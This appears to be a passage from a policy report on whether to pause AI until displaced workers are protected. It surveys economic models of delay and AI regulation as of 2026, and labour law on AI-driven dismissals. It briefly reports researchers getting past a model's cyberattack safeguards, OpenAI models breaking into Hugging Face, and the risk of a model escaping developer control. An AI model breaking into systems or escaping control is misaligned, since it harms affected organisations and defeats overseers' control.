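A halt could be more attractive if Congress could not pass or collect a tax, if AI took most office jobs within a year or two, before retraining could expand, or if the productivity gains turned out to be small. Workers' other options also matter. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider manual jobs, which it suggests could happen soon. Even in these cases, a halt would help workers only if they or the government used the time to prepare.

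### When the danger is catastrophe

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that a new technology may turn out to be disastrous and that some industries will be unable to stop using it if it does. Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. In their example, people start out believing there is a 20% chance of disaster, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, the believed chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

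Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that industries should adopt a transformative technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Under this approach, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. A more capable technology deserves more caution because a disaster would also do more damage.

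Their formula also implies an initial complete halt of about 18 years in the first case and nine in the second, partly because they assume that the new technology begins no better than the old one. That is not true of AI in 2026. They also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover AI's faults by using it, they learn less during a long halt, and cautious use in a few industries might be better.

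Acemoglu and Lensman count mass unemployment among the possible disasters. Someone who believes AI will cause enormous and irreversible job losses could therefore use their model to defend a long pause in AI to protect workers. The models of automation give much shorter or milder delays because they assume most workers eventually recover or retire.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when faster growth is worth a risk of extinction. Let g be the growth AI adds each year, δ the yearly chance that it kills everyone, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. Using AI for another year is worthwhile if

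g ≥ δ × v

Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates that v, the value of a year of life divided by annual spending, is about 6 in the United States today. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and spend about $40,000 a year. If AI adds 10% to growth and the risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6%, so AI is worth using. At a risk of 2%, the loss rises to 12%, which is more than the gain, so AI is not worth using.

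People also value their lives more as they get richer, so at some point they should stop advancing AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Appeal of extra money fades | Years of using AI | Rise in living standards | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Slowly | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1% | Faster | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
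| 2% | Slowly or faster | 0 | None | None |

Jones describes the yearly risks as "completely made up", and nobody knows whether the true figure is nearer 1%, 2% or something else. The model is most useful for showing that a small difference in estimates can make two reasonable people disagree completely about AI. It is little help in deciding how long a pause should last, because in the model AI is just as risky after a ten-year wait as it is today.

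*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models safety research as reducing the danger. The numbers in its scenario come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. One policy that first puts more computing into safety research cuts that chance to 8% and costs customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as the Project expects, the cheapest policy that meets Gan's limits on risk and delay spends seven and a half months on safety alone and costs customers about 4%.

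Gan's delays are short mainly because he caps the delay to any milestone at one year, the time he assumes a rival would need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a similar assumption and finds that a leader pausing alone keeps its lead for about 12 months. The best pause could be much longer with a treaty, or if safety research were less productive.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a one-year pause would cost the country $100 billion in lost gains from AI, about 0.3% of annual US output. Suppose it would also prevent a $50,000 loss for each worker who would otherwise have lost a job. If one simply adds up the dollars, the pause is worthwhile when it helps more than two million workers ($100 billion / $50,000).

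That treats a dollar lost by an unemployed clerk as equal to a dollar gained by a shareholder. Many people would give the clerk's dollar more weight, say three times as much. With that weighting, the pause is worthwhile if more than 667,000 workers would be displaced and nobody would compensate them.

Now add a compensation scheme that fully repays some of the workers. Taxpayers bear those workers' losses, which count at the ordinary rate, and only the workers whom the scheme misses count three times. For N workers, with a loss of L each, a share s whom the scheme reaches, a weight of w on uncompensated losses and a cost of delay of G, a pause is better than going ahead if

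N × L × [s + w(1 − s)] > G

| Share of workers compensated | Number of workers above which the pause is better |
|---|---|
| 0% | 667,000 |
| 50% | 1 million |
| 80% | 1.4 million |
| 100% | 2 million |

If AI would displace a million workers, the country should pause when its compensation scheme would reach fewer than half of them and go ahead when it would reach more. A strict rule that every worker must be protected first would continue the pause even at 80% coverage, when the losses count as $70 billion and the pause costs $30 billion more than it saves.

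The assumption that a year's pause saves each worker $50,000 is probably too high, because a pause mostly postpones job losses. Levy Yeyati estimates that displacing one extra worker at the busiest moment costs society 2.51 years of average earnings, about half of it borne by other people who have to wait longer to retrain. The same displacement five years later costs 1.22 years. If average earnings are $60,000, a five-year delay saves about $77,000 per worker, or roughly $15,000 for each year of delay. At $15,000, the break-even number of workers more than triples, to 2.2 million without compensation and 6.7 million with full compensation.

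Supporters of the condition might answer that the main purpose of the year is to set up the scheme. Suppose the pause prevents no losses but raises coverage from 20% to 80%, and each displaced worker loses $50,000 in total. For a million workers, the weighted loss falls from $130 billion to $70 billion. That $60 billion saving is still less than the cost of the pause, which would break even at about 1.7 million workers. The government could also let AI go ahead and compensate workers later, though Beraja and Zorzi's work suggests that, for people who can't borrow, late payments would be a poor substitute.

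The same calculation can justify a much longer pause if the danger is extinction. Jones cites a value of around $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American. For 340 million people, that comes to $3,400 trillion, without counting other countries or future generations. A one-year pause that costs $100 billion is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of everyone's death by one in 34,000. Each further year at the same cost would also be worthwhile if it cut the risk by as much again. The losses from displacement are limited by the number of workers and shrink as people find new jobs or retire, so a pause to protect workers should end much sooner.

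This argument for a long pause has a serious weakness, because nobody can measure a change in risk of one in 34,000. People who wanted to extend the pause could claim that another year would achieve that change, while those who wanted to end it could claim that a rival's progress had already cancelled the benefit.

### Medicines that arrive late

The largest loss from delay may be medical. If a year's pause caused 40,000 American patients to lose ten years of life each, the loss would be worth $100 billion at Jones's figure of $250,000 per year of life. Adding this to the other costs would double the break-even number of workers. It would make much less difference to the case for a pause meant to prevent extinction, which would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one in 17,000.

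Jones thinks medical progress could matter more than that. As people get richer, extra wealth loses much more of its appeal than extra years of life do, so an AI that greatly extended lives could justify large risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ordinary ageing and death. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive today are counted.

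Bostrom still sees a use for a pause. His abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), recommends for many cases moving quickly until AI reaches human-level ability, then pausing briefly before full deployment. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also cautions that he has left out important factors, including the view that reducing existential risk matters most. People who care about future generations have good reason to reject his conclusion, since they would lose everything in a catastrophe and relatively little from a delay. Some people alive now might too. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65, calls such arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

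A one-year pause on AI would probably delay most medicines by less than a year, because researchers could keep using existing models and new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. But a longer pause could delay the discovery of new drugs, and compensating clerks would not help the patients waiting for them.

A pause meant to protect workers could reduce this harm by exempting medical research, as New York's order on data centres does, because using AI to discover drugs displaces few clerical workers. Such an exemption would be harder to make in a pause meant to prevent catastrophe, because the most useful models may also be the most dangerous.

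## How the proposals compare with AI rules now in force

Governments already regulate frontier AI, mostly by requiring developers to disclose and manage its risks. Under nuclear law, by contrast, nobody may build a reactor until a regulator approves it. By December 2026, European, Chinese and American officials could all take an AI model off the market, but developers did not need their approval to train one, and none of these officials could hold a model back until displaced workers had help.

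### European duties and their delays

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to document how it built the model, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data.

If a model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the EU's AI Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

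A developer that has done all this does not have to wait for permission. The Commission acts mainly through checks and penalties, which it has been able to impose only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have the model withdrawn, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

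The EU's AI Office is small for its job. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs well over two thousand people. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

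The EU has also delayed part of the Act through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses in fields such as education and employment from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties on general-purpose models did not change, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the law for a broad pause on regulation.

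The employment rules include the Act's main duty to workers. Employers must tell staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. This duty, which is now delayed too, covers software that helps to hire, monitor or dismiss people. An insurer would have to tell its claims clerks if it used AI to choose which of them to dismiss, but not just because AI had taken over claims handling.

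### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

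Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which is the closest it comes to a duty toward workers. It does not give any official the power to stop a release.

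New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The stricter version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act closer to California's law. The prohibition was the closest either state came to a nuclear-style rule, although it would not have required developers to get approval before releasing a model.

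### China's registration system

China comes closer than Europe or the American states to requiring permission before a service launches. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, must accept the registration before the service can launch. The agency had registered 346 services by March 2025.

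The assessment mostly covers what the model writes. The official standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. A model could pass easily and still be dangerously good at hacking or hard to control. The rules also exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public, so they would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a superintelligence for its own use. China therefore has the kind of licensing procedure campaigners want, but applies it largely to a different danger.

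### The United Nations

The UN has no binding rules on frontier AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to summarise evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The panel does not tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly also set up a dialogue on AI governance, with the first two rounds scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. A scientific panel could help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, which affects whether they would keep to a joint pause.

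### Voluntary access and a compulsory letter

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That limited release may come before the public one. Under the order's terms, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

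The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if agencies define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The test also covers only hacking, so a model would not be covered just because it might help someone make a pathogen or escape its developer's control by some other means.

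Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two versions of a new model. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released both versions on 9 June. It offered Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

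The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, cites the former White House adviser David Sacks, who said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method exposed a few vulnerabilities that several weaker models could also find.

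Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable became available again the next day.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

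The order's legal basis is shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can distil the model from its answers alone. But under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can work out the source code from it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

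In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover remote access. If a court agreed, the government would lose its quickest way to stop a model.

### Whether this is licensing

In October, Adam Conner (2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare. He makes the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. He argues that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it.

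His best evidence is the government's later treatment of OpenAI. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given it "the green light" for a broad launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours innovation, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), so the suspicion is not confined to Trump's opponents on the left.

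If licensing means that an activity is forbidden until a regulator approves it, Conner's claim was true of Fable and Mythos for 18 days in June, at least for foreign users. It is less accurate for other models. OpenAI needed no licence for GPT-5.6 and could lawfully have refused the request, though it was under strong pressure after seeing what the government could do to a competitor. Unlike the owner of a new reactor, a developer willing to risk a letter could still release a model first and argue afterward.

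The wording of the executive order doesn't quite support Conner's claim that the letter starkly contradicts it. The order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, and a later section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Commerce relied on one of those laws. The administration therefore followed the text of the order but did much of what most readers would have thought it ruled out.

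The government has the power of a licensing authority without the usual procedure. A company applying to build a reactor can read the rules, see the regulator's reasons and challenge the decision in court. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the government and Anthropic settled the Fable dispute through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the controls or what would satisfy officials in future.

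The voluntary framework is secret too. The White House finished it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judges accountability by whether outsiders can see what a regulated body does, whether someone can make it explain itself, and whether it faces consequences. He rates American regulation of AI medical devices as strong on accountability because manufacturers submit evidence, expert committees question it in public, and the regulator can order a recall. These ratings are one researcher's judgment. By the same test, the letter to Anthropic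 had consequences, but the public saw little of the evidence and heard no formal explanation.

The government's power under export rules is also limited. Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, and Americans lost access only because the company could not tell them from foreigners. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving Americans. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so the government might struggle to use them against a model that anyone can download.

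Conner and Rozenshtein want Congress to replace this arrangement with a proper legal process. Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic has asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order has already supplied one necessary part, a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous. If Congress did want licensing, officials could build on that test.

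### The rules and proposals side by side

The first seven rows of the table are existing rules and institutions, though New York's law does not take effect until January. The last four are proposals.

| Regime | What triggers it | Approval first? | Who can stop a release | Chips controlled? | Maximum penalty | Duty to workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Any such model, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | No | European Commission | No | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |
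| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, mostly for large companies | No | Nobody | No | $1 million per violation | Protects whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and a large company | No | Nobody | No | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| China's generative AI rules | A public service that may influence opinion | Yes, in practice | Cyberspace Administration | No | Suspension, and penalties under other laws | None |
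| US order of June 2026 | Hacking ability on a secret test | No | Nobody | No | None | None |
| US export controls | A listed item or a letter to the company | Yes | Commerce Department | Yes, when exported | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nothing | No | Nobody | No | None | None |
| Sanders and Casar ban | 10²⁵ operations, or forbidden abilities | Yes | New federal department | None announced | 20 years in prison, and dissolution of the company | None announced |
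| Belfield's plan | 10²⁶ FLOP | Eventually | National regulators | Yes | Sanctions and loss of access to chips | None |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10²² FLOP, with a ban above 10²⁴ | Yes | American and Chinese inspectors | Yes | None fixed | None, though leaders might add one |
| Data-centre bill | Building a large AI data centre | Future laws must require it | Depends on those laws | Yes, when exported | None set | Laws to prevent displacement |

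Five of the seven existing regimes require no approval, so most current law relies on disclosure and risk management. But the two that do require it are in the countries with the most advanced AI, and the European Commission can remove a model after its release. Advocates of nuclear-style control are therefore no longer asking for a wholly new government power to stop a model. The main change under a licensing system would be that developers must satisfy officials before they can start, whereas under European law officials must find a reason to intervene after a developer has gone ahead.

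The proposals would also impose controls earlier. No existing rule in the table requires developers to get permission before training a model. The European duty to notify can apply before training has finished, and California's rules cover risks from internal use, but officials in neither place can block a training run in advance. Earlier control matters because the break-ins of July 2026 happened while developers were still testing their models.

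Belfield proposed in 2024 that AI developers, like nuclear plant operators, should eventually have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that their work is acceptably safe. They could not begin a frontier training run until the regulator accepted it. He expected this requirement to grow out of the duties US developers then had to notify the government of frontier training runs and share their safety tests. Trump revoked the order behind those duties on his first day back in office, so a future president would have to restore them before requiring safety cases.

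The same model can also be covered by some of these rules and proposals but not others. A model that a large company trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would face Europe's extra duties and the Sanders and Casar pause, but not California's law. It would be 30 times over the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The amount of compute would not matter in China or under the American order.

The penalties vary even more. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU $1.5 billion for breaking its rules on general-purpose models, but no more than $1 million for a single violation in California. American law in June already allowed up to 20 years in prison for an executive who wilfully defied the Commerce Department's letter, which is also the maximum sentence in the Sanders and Casar bill.

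Current law most resembles nuclear non-proliferation in its controls on chips. The United States has required licences to sell its best AI chips to China since 2022. However, these controls apply at the border, and nobody keeps a register of chips inside the country or inspects how their owners use them, both of which nuclear safeguards would require. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a rule that would have capped chip exports to many other countries.

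None of the existing regimes delays the development or release of a model until workers have new jobs, training or income. Among the proposals, only the data-centre bill has such a condition, and it would delay the construction of data centres, not the development or release of models.

### What employers owe the workers they replace

Protection for workers comes mostly from labour law, which applies to employers that use AI, not the companies that develop it. In the United States, employers are usually required to give notice. A 1988 federal law generally requires those with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or site closure. It does not require them to say whether AI was involved, offer severance pay or reconsider. New York requires 90 days' notice and asks employers about automation, though they have been reluctant to admit to it. Since 2023, New Jersey has also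 required large employers to pay laid-off workers a week's wages for each year of service.

Under a 1998 EU directive, employers planning collective redundancies must also consult workers' representatives on ways to avoid the redundancies or reduce the harm, "with a view to reaching an agreement". The dismissals generally cannot take effect until 30 days after the employer notifies a public authority. In Germany, a works council elected by employees can often go to arbitration to obtain a "social plan", which usually includes severance pay.

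Consultation requirements can delay the use of new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because it had begun using them before it finished consulting its works council. This is about as close as any law now in force comes to "not until workers are protected", but it still falls far short. French consultations usually last between one and three months, the council's opinion does not bind the employer, and the company may then start using the tools without paying anyone.

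The Netherlands has something closer to licensing. A Dutch employer normally needs permission from a public agency to dismiss permanent staff for economic reasons, unless the worker agrees to leave. The employer must show that the jobs are disappearing and that it can't place the workers elsewhere in the company within a reasonable time, with training if necessary. The agency leaves employers a good deal of freedom to reorganise, so it is unlikely to protect a job just because a person could still do it. But the procedure shows that a government can require permission for the dismissal that harms the worker without restricting the AI.

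Chinese workers have won some of the most direct rulings on AI. A Beijing man who collected map data lost his job after his employer automated the work. The company cited a provision allowing dismissal when a "major change in objective circumstances" makes a contract impossible to carry out. Arbitrators rejected this argument, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not pass the risk of that choice on to its staff. The city's labour authorities published the case as an example in December 2025.

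A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in a case publicised in spring 2026. A technology company had told a quality-control supervisor that AI could do much of his work, offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled the dismissal unlawful and did not consider the offer reasonable, since it meant a 40% pay cut.

Employers in China can still replace workers with AI under some conditions, despite headlines that the country has banned it. Both employers could keep their software. The main cost of an unlawful dismissal is double severance, so someone with ten years' service would typically get about 20 months' pay instead of 10. Workers can instead ask for their jobs back. Chinese law also expressly permits mass layoffs after a "major technological innovation" if the employer has tried to change the workers' contracts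 first, explained the plan to the union or staff, and reported it to the authorities. The court cases guide later decisions but don't strictly bind other courts.

Even so, doubling the cost of a dismissal gives an employer some reason to retrain people whom AI could replace. It requires no compute threshold, definition of superintelligence or pause. But like notice and consultation, it protects only people who already have a job, not the young people whom companies never hire.
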